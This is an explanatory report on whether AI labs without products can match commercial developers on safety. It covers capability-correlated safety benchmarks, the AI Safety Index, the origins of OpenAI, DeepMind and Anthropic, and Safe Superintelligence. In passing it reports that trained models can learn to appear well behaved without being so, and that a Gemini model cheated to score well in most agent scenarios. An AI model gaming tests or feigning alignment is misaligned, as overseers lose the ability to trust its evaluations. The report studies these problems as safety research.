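# Can AI labs without commercial products keep pace on safety with developers that ship models?

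## What is a research-only lab, and what would keeping pace on safety mean?

A research-only lab builds or studies advanced artificial intelligence (AI) without selling a product in the near term. A commercial frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains some of the most capable models available and sells access to them. People who work on AI safety disagree about which is better placed to make AI safe.

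The case against products is that they distort safety work. A company with customers has launch dates, and another month of testing means a month without income from the new product. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gives this argument some support. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came near agreed danger lines, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the Index's reviewers, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This evidence is more about competition than products, though, since a lab without customers can also have rivals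 if several labs want to reach the same goal first.

The argument for products is that they fund safety work and show researchers how models fail in use. Revenue pays for the computing power researchers need to train and test models, and users run into failures that testers didn't anticipate. OpenAI, for example, regularly reports on malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted. The Index lists those reports among the company's strengths, and a lab without users would have no such misuse to study.

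### How developers build a model, and where safety work comes in

Work on a model begins with training. The developer runs a large amount of text through a neural network, a program governed by billions of adjustable numbers, and an algorithm changes those numbers until the network predicts the next fragment of text well. This takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Running the finished model to produce answers, called inference, also takes compute. Safety staff can contribute from the start by filtering the training text to remove material such as instructions for making pathogens. Most work on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, comes in a later round of training. People or other models grade the network's answers, and the algorithm shifts it towards answers with high grades. A model trained this way can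 learn to appear well behaved without being so. Much alignment research therefore studies what models actually learn from the grading.

Evaluators then test whether the model can do dangerous things, such as carrying out a cyberattack or copying itself to other machines. Some run trials in which volunteers attempt a harmful task with and without the model's help. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. Some developers bring in outsiders for this before release.

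Staff often start using a model before the public does, for instance to write code. Safety work during this stage, called internal deployment, means monitoring what the model does and limiting what it can access. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks before broad internal use "rather than after", so even a leading developer has room to improve at a stage that involves no customers.

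Release can be gradual. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model, and opened it to the public on 9 July 2026. At release, developers also decide which requests to block and which customers to vet. A developer gives up most of that control if it publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Deployment feedback is what a developer learns after release from usage logs, complaints, misuse and failures. Some developers have a policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models gradually so that they and society can learn from each one.

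A lab that trains models and sells nothing does everything up to and including internal use, and stops there.

### Builders and safety research organisations

Research-only labs come in two kinds. A research-only builder trains its own advanced models. OpenAI was one in its first years, and Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, is one now. Its website has described "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses human intellectual ability across a broad range of tasks. The plan to work towards it without releasing intermediate products is known as a straight shot. A safety research organisation mainly studies models that others have made. One example is the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit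 that publishes research and designs safety tests. A builder has to fund large training runs, whereas a safety research organisation can do a lot with researchers, modest compute and access to other people's models.

Some labs fall between research-only and commercial. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and for years funded research that had little to do with selling anything, so DeepMind could work much like a research-only builder. A lab can also sell tools without selling a model of its own. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, launched Tinker, a platform on which outside researchers and developers customise AI models. A lab with such a product earns revenue and learns something about what people do with models, but it learns less about how its own model fails when the public uses it.

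The press and investors use the term "neolab" for a young, researcher-led AI company that raises large sums before it has products. Singh, citing The Economist, reports that 29 neolabs were founded over two years and raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial offering, so most were research-only labs at the time of the count. Only slightly more than half had published any code.

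### Three meanings of keeping pace

Whether research-only labs keep pace on safety depends on the measure. One measure is whether a lab's own models are as safe as commercial developers' models of similar capability. Another is whether the lab contributes as much to shared knowledge through published methods, tests and findings. A third is whether its work changes what other developers build.

All of these measure labs against the industry rather than against the danger, and matching commercial developers would be a modest achievement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that responsible AI infrastructure is not keeping up with the speed of deployment, and the best overall grade in the AI Safety Index is a C+.

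A lab can do well on shared knowledge but badly on influence. For example, other researchers took up the Center for AI Safety's criticism of how BBQ scores are used, but developers, at least on this matter, did not. BBQ is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, that tests for social bias by asking about short scenes. Some questions can be answered from the text, and for others the right reply is that nobody could know. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the Center, found that scores on the answerable questions mainly reflect general ability. It criticized developers such as Google DeepMind for presenting those scores as safety results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that BBQ accuracy tracks reasoning tests more closely than it tracks other tests of bias, and that it is often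 the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

### Why safety progress is hard to measure

A more capable model is safer in that it makes fewer careless mistakes, but more dangerous in that it is more useful to someone planning harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, notes that GPT-5 may count as less safe than the far weaker GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon.

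Ren and colleagues set out to find how much of what safety benchmarks measure is simply general capability. They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the scores in a matrix *B* with a row for each model and a column for each test. After standardising the columns they computed the first principal component, PC₁, which is the direction along which the models differ most. Each model then gets a single number:

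capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This single score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between the chat models. For each safety benchmark, the researchers then computed the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and the safety score, which measures how similarly the two rank the models. At 100 per cent the rankings are identical, and a negative value means more capable models tend to score as less safe. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, and the researchers treated anything below 40 per cent as low.

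| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
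| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A developer can raise its score on those by training a bigger model and then describe the gain as safety progress, which the researchers call safetywashing. Whether a benchmark tracks capability can depend on the metric. Calibration, for example, means being right 70 per cent of the time when one claims 70 per cent confidence. Measured by the Brier score, a common formula, it correlated with accuracy at 95.5 per cent across the language models, but by another common formula the correlation was only 20.1 per cent. The Brier score's correlation is higher because it adds to the calibration error a second term, which shrinks as the model becomes more accurate.

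The lab with the most compute will tend to look safest on TruthfulQA whatever its safety staff do, while a weak model looks safe on WMDP because it lacks the hazardous knowledge the benchmark tests for. A small research-only lab could therefore seem to trail on TruthfulQA and lead on WMDP without having done any safety work, so models have to be compared at the same level of capability.

The study covers only models from 2024 or earlier, and a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences between scores. Where all the models score within a narrow band, a targeted safety technique may still change the score far more than extra capability does. Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, a much broader claim than a table of correlations can support.

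Later work mostly supports the central finding but adds a difficulty. Desai and colleagues compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests with the same safety label often rank models quite differently. Two tests were more likely to agree if they shared a scoring format than if they claimed to measure the same thing. The researchers say a word like "bias" may cover several separate properties, so they don't take the disagreement as proof that the tests are bad.

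The same problem affects agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In the preprint *Safety, or Just Capability?*, independent researchers Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three agent-safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, came first on AgentHarm, which scores how little of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents' actions. It may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it is bad at any long task. On another measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with usable results.

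Results for newer models are similarly mixed. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports figures from a public tracker of how models behave as agents, run by the AI safety startup Gray Swan. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated to score well on 62.8 per cent of the relevant scenarios, against 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But two other Google models were best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they process, so which developer ranks as safest depends on the test.

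Influence is even harder to trace. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) interviewed makers of safety benchmarks and found that they often did not know whether developers, or anyone else, used their tests. A safety research organisation may therefore be unable to tell whether its work changes what companies build.

### What the AI Safety Index grades

The AI Safety Index, whose Summer 2026 edition appeared in July, is the most visible attempt to compare whole organisations. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the companies, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and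 Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, which covers preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities.

No research-only lab is among the nine. The Institute picks companies that have deployed the most capable models, or once did and still invest in new ones, so a lab that has never released a model cannot qualify. The Center for AI Safety is not one of the nine, but its benchmarks supply one of the indicators.

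Some indicators would not apply to a lab without products, such as whether it marks AI-generated output or publishes the standing instructions for its deployed models. Others would apply unchanged, including monitoring of internal use, published safety research, whistleblower protection and a legal structure that puts safety before profit. A research-only lab would probably still score badly. The grades are based mainly on public documents, which the Institute concedes makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, which a company aiming straight for superintelligence is unlikely to do. Mistral, which releases open-weight models and came last, has objected that the framework does not suit how it works, according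 to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report published by NDTV.

Public trackers such as Gray Swan's do not fill the gap, because they test models that outsiders can run. A lab that releases no models can still publish its methods for others to judge. But only its staff can check whether its models are as safe as commercial ones, unless it lets outside testers in.

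## Why did OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic turn to products?

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all began as research groups with nothing to sell and are now commercial frontier developers. They turned to products for different reasons. OpenAI's founders wanted to match Google's computing power, DeepMind's owner needed competitive models, and Anthropic's founders believed that safety research required expensive models. The three histories therefore only partly support the conclusion that nobody can do advanced AI research for long without customers.

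### OpenAI

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Under its charter, it was "not organised for the private gain of any person", according to Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*. Musk later testified that he wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014.

Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), the nonprofit raised only about $135 million, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

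At first this didn't look like a serious problem, because the founders thought good ideas mattered more than big computers. Sutskever said so to Musk in February 2016, in one of the emails OpenAI later published to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk (OpenAI, 2024, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*). By June 2017, when OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, he had changed his mind and told Musk that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. In the past, he explained, a lab with more machines could run more experiments at once but couldn't run a single large experiment any faster, so a university could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to join hundreds of processors together and run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. As a result, the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown by a factor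 of 10 to 100.

OpenAI's immediate computing costs were modest, but its founders worried about how much they expected them to grow. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the processors used to train neural networks. He estimated that the expansion would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. OpenAI spent about $30 million on computing in 2017, Brockman testified, according to CNA's *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*. Sutskever thought hardware spending would have to rise exponentially every year, and that OpenAI could eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work, with less than $10 billion of hardware. He also estimated that Google Brain, Google's in-house AI research group, already had around 100,000 GPUs.

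In the summer of 2017 the founders, Musk included, agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. The talks broke down because Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, and the others refused. He withheld funding during the negotiations, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. Brockman's notes from that November, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), record Musk complaining that he had not expected to supply 70 per cent of the cash. He had given about $38 million by May 2017, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, so the lab had probably received a little over $50 million in cash by then. Although OpenAI had no customers to please, it depended heavily on one donor.

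The founders then looked for money elsewhere. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he had approached were interested in donating and had a "very large appetite" for investing. For a few weeks the founders considered raising $10 billion by selling a new cryptocurrency, then dropped the idea. Musk, who had proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, left the board in February. That December he wrote to his former colleagues that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

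In March 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, though Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, testified that most people at Microsoft were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims (WTOP News, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, 2026).

OpenAI created its capped-profit company to attract investors. It could have sold products as a nonprofit, which may earn profits but may not distribute them to shareholders, as Roytburg (2026) explains in *Musk vs. Altman*, drawing on a professor of nonprofit law. When OpenAI announced the Microsoft deal, it wrote that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it would license some of its technology instead. Less than a year later, in June 2020, it opened its language model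 GPT-3 to paying developers, citing the cost of its research as one reason. It released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the end of 2023, Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose, and removed the cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still formally controls the company and holds shares that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026. AI Central's *A Billion-Dollar Myth* describes expert testimony that Microsoft's share is now worth more than the Foundation's. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyer said in his closing argument that the Foundation had hired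 its first employees only a month before the trial and mainly gave out grants. If he was right, very little of the original research lab remains in the nonprofit.

### What the Musk litigation showed about motives

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring while the case was pending. She wrote that whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. So the court never decided whether OpenAI's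 leaders had broken a duty to the nonprofit.

The trial put many private documents on record, and some suggest that the founders wanted to get rich. In 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" His stake is now worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Sutskever testified that his is worth about $7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Ilya Sutskever discloses $7bn OpenAI stake during Musk-OpenAI litigation*. But a large stake in 2026 is weak evidence of what someone wanted in 2017, when few people expected OpenAI to be worth this much.

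A letter from September 2017 is better evidence. In it, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk and Altman that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions in the negotiations, and that this was why they hadn't resisted Musk's demand for control. OpenAI published the letter itself. A company in a lawsuit has a strong reason to choose documents that make it look good, so this admission deserves more weight than the rest of the collection.

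Other documents support the founders' claim that they needed the money. Altman testified that a for-profit was the only way to raise enough to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In his notes of 6 November 2017, Brockman ranked a public benefit corporation with suitable control first, a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second, and quitting to start something else third. Sutskever said the same day that he somewhat preferred the corporation but could be happy in a nonprofit. That September, Musk had registered a public benefit corporation as a possible successor to OpenAI. He repeatedly told the others that they had no chance against Google without far more money, but he also wanted them to join Tesla, which gave him a reason to make the alternatives look hopeless.

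In his notes, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018 and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster." The nonprofit never raised $150 million in donations, even over its whole history, so he had good reason to worry about the future. But OpenAI had not yet stalled for lack of money when its founders decided, based on a forecast, that they wanted investors.

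The forecast was correct, at least for a company that wanted to build the most powerful models. It also favoured the structure that would make the founders rich, and the documents can't show whether the forecast or the money mattered more to them. If the nonprofit had found a donor with $10 billion, the founders' choice of structure would have been better evidence of their motives.

### DeepMind

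Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Hassabis has said he sold the company to get computing power and spend less time raising money. After that, DeepMind did not have to sell anything to the public, and its owner bore the cost. DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019. In 2019 Alphabet, Google's parent company, also wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

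In 2020, DeepMind's revenue jumped to £826 million and it reported its first profit, of about £44 million. Its customers were other Alphabet companies, which paid it for research and for technology to use in their own products. The profit therefore mostly reflects what Alphabet decided to pay its own subsidiary, and is weak evidence of whether DeepMind could have supported itself.

DeepMind's researchers had to share computing power even though the lab had a rich owner. In his July 2017 email, Sutskever estimated that DeepMind allowed each researcher 50 GPUs for exploratory work and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players. He had heard that heavy use at Google Brain reduced DeepMind's quotas. These were a competitor's guesses, partly based on hearsay, but they are consistent with DeepMind depending on its parent company for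 machines as well as money.

DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking more independence from Google. They proposed several legal structures, including one that nonprofits use, arguing that a single company should not control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind, under Hassabis. The combined group's main task was to build Gemini, the family of models that Google now sells and uses in its own products.

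Alphabet turned DeepMind towards products when a competitor threatened Alphabet's main business. DeepMind had not run out of money. Its losses were small next to Alphabet's profits, and Alphabet could have kept covering them. For nine years DeepMind had the almost unlimited funding that many research-only labs would like, but it had no legal means to stop Alphabet from giving it a different job.

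### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. It raised $124 million that May in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on the risks of AI. In April 2022 it raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a prominent donor to similar causes. So Anthropic had raised about $700 million before it had a product, roughly five times what OpenAI ever received in donations. Its first large backers probably put less pressure on it to sell something quickly than ordinary investors would have.

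Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and could have released it that year, but decided to use it for safety research instead. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and Anthropic began offering Claude to businesses in March 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay published the same month, Anthropic explained that it had started to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The idea is that releasing a model ahead of all others puts more pressure on competitors than matching what they already offer. Holding Claude back can't have delayed a race between AI companies by much, since ChatGPT set one off within months.

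*Core Views* is also the best-known argument by a safety-minded developer for building frontier models. It begins with the observation that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. Very powerful systems could therefore arrive soon, and nobody knows how to make them reliably safe. Anthropic concludes that researchers should test their ideas on real models as they go, and it gives four reasons why these should be large ones:

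- Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers can't study them in weaker ones.
- Some safety methods need a capable model to work at all. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written set of principles, which a weak model does badly.
- A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers have to follow how it changes with scale.
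- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

Anthropic acknowledged that safety researchers may speed up the development they are worried about if they build frontier models, but may spend their time on problems that no longer matter if they stay far behind the frontier.

All four are reasons to have a very capable model, and none involves a customer. Labs turn to products because such models are expensive and sales help pay for them. Someone who accepts all four reasons could still prefer a lab that lives on investment or donations, as Anthropic did for its first two years, or prefer that researchers work on other companies' models. But those companies decide what outsiders may see and can withdraw their access, and Anthropic's founders had just left the company whose models they would most have wanted to study.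 Anthropic also had an interest in the essay's conclusion, since it wrote the essay as it was putting its first product on the market.

### Do these cases show that products are necessary?

OpenAI and Anthropic both raised money from investors before they sold products. OpenAI took Microsoft's investment eleven months before it opened GPT-3 to paying developers, and Anthropic released Claude nearly two years after its first funding round. This order is equally consistent with two opposing explanations. One is that founders turn to products because investors expect a return. The other is that each generation of models costs more than the last, so a lab eventually needs more money than investors will give to a company with no income.

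Sales alone have not paid for frontier research either. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), so investors covered much of the rest. For a company in that position, revenue pays some of the bills and persuades investors that they will get their money back. A lab without products has to persuade them in some other way, perhaps with its founders' reputations or research results, which is harder to keep up year after year but not impossible.

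How much money a lab needs depends on what it is trying to do. OpenAI's founders measured themselves against Google from the start, and in December 2018 Musk gave the lab no chance of "being relevant to DeepMind/Google". A lab that wants to train the most powerful model in the world needs roughly as much money as its richest competitor has, while one that wants to find out why models deceive people, or how to check their work, may need much less. The OpenAI emails contain a lot about the cost of the first goal and almost nothing about the cost of the second. *Core Views* argues that the two goals are linked, and if that's right, even a lab that cares only about safety has to spend nearly as much as a frontier developer.

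The three cases are also connected. Musk helped found OpenAI in response to Google and DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where their work on large models persuaded them of the value of scale. The people involved shared a theory about how AI would advance and worried about one another's progress, so their similar decisions are weaker evidence than the same decisions by three unconnected groups would be.

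Selection bias is another problem. We study these labs because they became leading developers, and a company can now hardly become one without large revenue or a parent that has it. Labs that stayed small rarely come up in the discussion. The Allen Institute for AI, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, is still a nonprofit and publishes open models, though they are not among the most capable. Its history suggests that a lab can survive without customers if it gives up on leading the field. Products don't guarantee success either. Element AI, a Canadian company that set out to sell AI to businesses, raised more than $250 million and then sold itself to the software company ServiceNow in 2020. A fairer test would compare all the AI labs founded in the 2010s that sold products with all those that didn't. Even then, founders who chose to sell products may have differed from the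 others in ambition or access to money, which could explain the results.

The biggest change since these labs turned to products is that far more private capital is available. In November 2017, according to Brockman's notes, Musk predicted that donors who saw a figure of $10 billion would "run to the hills". Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI closed a single funding round of $122 billion in March 2026. Neolabs, most of them without a product, have raised billions more. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told WTOP News that investing in AI used to be speculative and is now "traditional investment in something we know works." Investors know this largely because ChatGPT and its competitors attracted so many paying users, and labs without products are now benefiting from that success.

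The cost of competing has grown too. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than 1,600 times what it spent in 2017. The $10 billion that its founders once thought might be enough to build AGI would now cover about ten weeks of that spending. A new lab can raise more than OpenAI could have raised as a nonprofit and still be further behind the leaders than OpenAI was behind Google. Most of this new money comes from investors who expect their shares to gain value, though they may be willing to wait longer for a product than Microsoft was in 2019.

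## What has Safe Superintelligence shown so far?

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest current example of a lab whose investors are willing to wait. It has raised about $8 billion since June 2024 without releasing a model, a product or a paper. This shows that a research-only lab can get money and chips, at least if its founder is as well known as Ilya Sutskever. It is much harder to tell whether such a lab does good safety work, because SSI has given outsiders almost nothing to examine.

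### The founding promise

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. A month later he founded SSI with Daniel Levy, who had also worked at OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, as Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune. He had a reason to be wary of products. OpenAI's shift towards them reportedly left his team there with fewer resources for studying the risks of advanced AI, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting.

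The founding statement on SSI's website is only a couple of hundred words long. In it, the founders promise "one goal and one product", which spares them "management overhead or product cycles", and a business model that will insulate safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressures. They plan to work on safety and capabilities together, advancing capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

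The business model isn't explained in the statement, but judging from the funding rounds, it is roughly that investors buy shares and SSI spends the money on research. A delay to fix a safety problem therefore costs SSI salaries and compute, but no sales. This protection lasts until the cash runs out, and then depends on whether investors will buy more shares in a company with no income.

This arrangement protects SSI from pressure from customers but not from competitors. If Sutskever believed that another developer was about to build superintelligence, he would have a strong reason to hurry, and the phrase "as fast as possible" hardly rules that out. The founders also gave no test for whether safety is ahead of capabilities and named nobody outside the company to judge this.

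Sutskever has at least said that by safe he means "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'", as quoted in GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* Trust and safety is the internet industry's name for work such as removing abusive content. A lab that worries mainly about catastrophes can do without much of what commercial developers learn from complaints about offensive answers. But it would still want to know how criminals use models to break into computers, and without users it doesn't find that out for itself.

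### Money, staff and secrecy

SSI has raised money three times, according to the timeline on the forecasting company FutureSearch's page *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026).

| Date | Sum raised | Valuation of SSI | Who gave the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | SSI |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Press reports |
| July 2026 | About $5 billion | Not disclosed | A person briefed on the deal |

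SSI's first funding round came from Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel and NFDG, an investment firm Gross himself ran with a partner, according to SSI's *Updates* (2025). By February 2025, Fortune (2025) was discussing a $30 billion valuation for SSI, which had no product ready. Anthropic's valuation was about $60 billion at the time.

Published totals for SSI's funding differ. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, an August 2026 report in the Israeli newspaper Globes, gives $7 billion, while Singh, citing The Economist, gives $8 billion. The higher total is more likely to be right, because the rounds in the table add up to $8 billion. Globes also reports that about $5 billion came from Nvidia, which would leave only $2 billion of its $7 billion total for two earlier rounds that raised $3 billion.

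The $8 billion that investors have put into SSI is about 60 times what OpenAI raised in donations as a nonprofit, but only about two months of what OpenAI expects to spend on compute in 2026. SSI can make its money last much longer because it has few staff and no users to serve. It had about 20 employees in early 2025, according to JNS. *Safe Superintelligence*, a copy of the company's Wikipedia article, gives 50 for July 2025, and Globes reported more than 50 a year later. That is roughly $160 million per employee, most of which SSI presumably plans to spend on compute.

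Investors seem to have known very little about Safe Superintelligence (SSI) when they bought shares, though outsiders can't tell for sure. JNS relays that SSI discouraged employees from mentioning the company on LinkedIn, and that job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, a container that blocks signals, before entering the office. Sutskever told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from the methods used at OpenAI. James Cham, an investor whose firm had not bought shares, called the company "super-high risk".

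Some of this secrecy may be good for safety. If someone stole a very capable model, they could run it without the developer's safeguards, and a lab that takes phones from visitors is at least thinking about theft. But the same measures protect trade secrets, and no outsider has reported on how well SSI guards its models.

In April 2025 Google's cloud business announced that SSI would use its tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for AI, and Reuters reported that SSI had so far relied mainly on these. Longterm Wiki lists both Nvidia and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, among SSI's investors before the 2026 deal. SSI had therefore gained the backing of two of the most important suppliers of AI chips without having a product.

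### Meta's offer and the loss of a founder

Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in June 2025, and Sutskever refused. Gross left SSI on 29 June and joined Meta's new superintelligence group. In a message to staff and investors, Sutskever wrote that he was now chief executive and that the technical team still reported to him. He didn't name Meta, but wrote that SSI was "flattered" by possible buyers' interest and meant to finish its work. He also wrote that it had the computing power and people it needed.

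SSI's refusal to sell to Meta is the best evidence that its founding promise influences its decisions. A sale would have made its shareholders a lot of money quickly and put the lab inside a company with products to improve, as happened to DeepMind. But SSI stayed independent only because the people in control didn't want to sell. It has published no rule that would stop a later chief executive, or Sutskever himself, from accepting an offer. Gross's departure also shows that a rich competitor can hire people away from a lab it can't buy. The damage seems to have been limited, since Sutskever later said nobody else from SSI had gone to Meta.

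### The Nvidia deal

On 27 July 2026, SSI and Nvidia announced a long-term partnership in which Nvidia would invest in SSI and give it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform. They didn't disclose the sum, but *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, put it at $5 billion. Bloomberg had reported the amount earlier.

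SSI wrote on X that the money would "10x our compute in the next 12 months", according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. SSI has never published how much compute it started with, so outsiders can't calculate the new total. FutureSearch guesses that SSI had 20 to 70 megawatts of computing capacity before the deal and will have several hundred afterwards, but it bases this on SSI's funding and size, not on a disclosed chip count.

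SSI also wrote that it had "reached the point where our research is worth scaling". This suggests that it spent its first two years on fairly small experiments and now wants to test whether the results hold in much larger models. That would make its long silence less strange. It would also mean that the most dangerous part of SSI's work is only beginning, because its safety methods could fail in larger models, a risk Anthropic raised in *Core Views*.

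Nvidia is the only outside organisation known to have looked closely at SSI's research recently. The companies' announcement, *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026), describes "rare access into the company's closely guarded research" and a new direction towards "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence". SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia credited SSI with significant research milestones, but the announcement mentions none.

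Nvidia's decision to invest is some evidence that SSI has promising ideas, since Nvidia employs many people who could recognise an empty claim. It is much weaker evidence about safety. Nvidia sells chips to AI labs, and Globes expects SSI to return the investment by buying them. Nvidia also gets SSI's advice on the design of future hardware. These are good commercial reasons for the deal even if SSI's alignment research is no better than anyone else's. Reuters reported that the two sides reached their agreement within weeks, which is not much time to examine whether a new kind of AI system is safe.

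### Sutskever's change of mind about the straight shot

SSI originally planned to release nothing before superintelligence. Sutskever had become less sure of this plan by 25 November 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released an interview with him.

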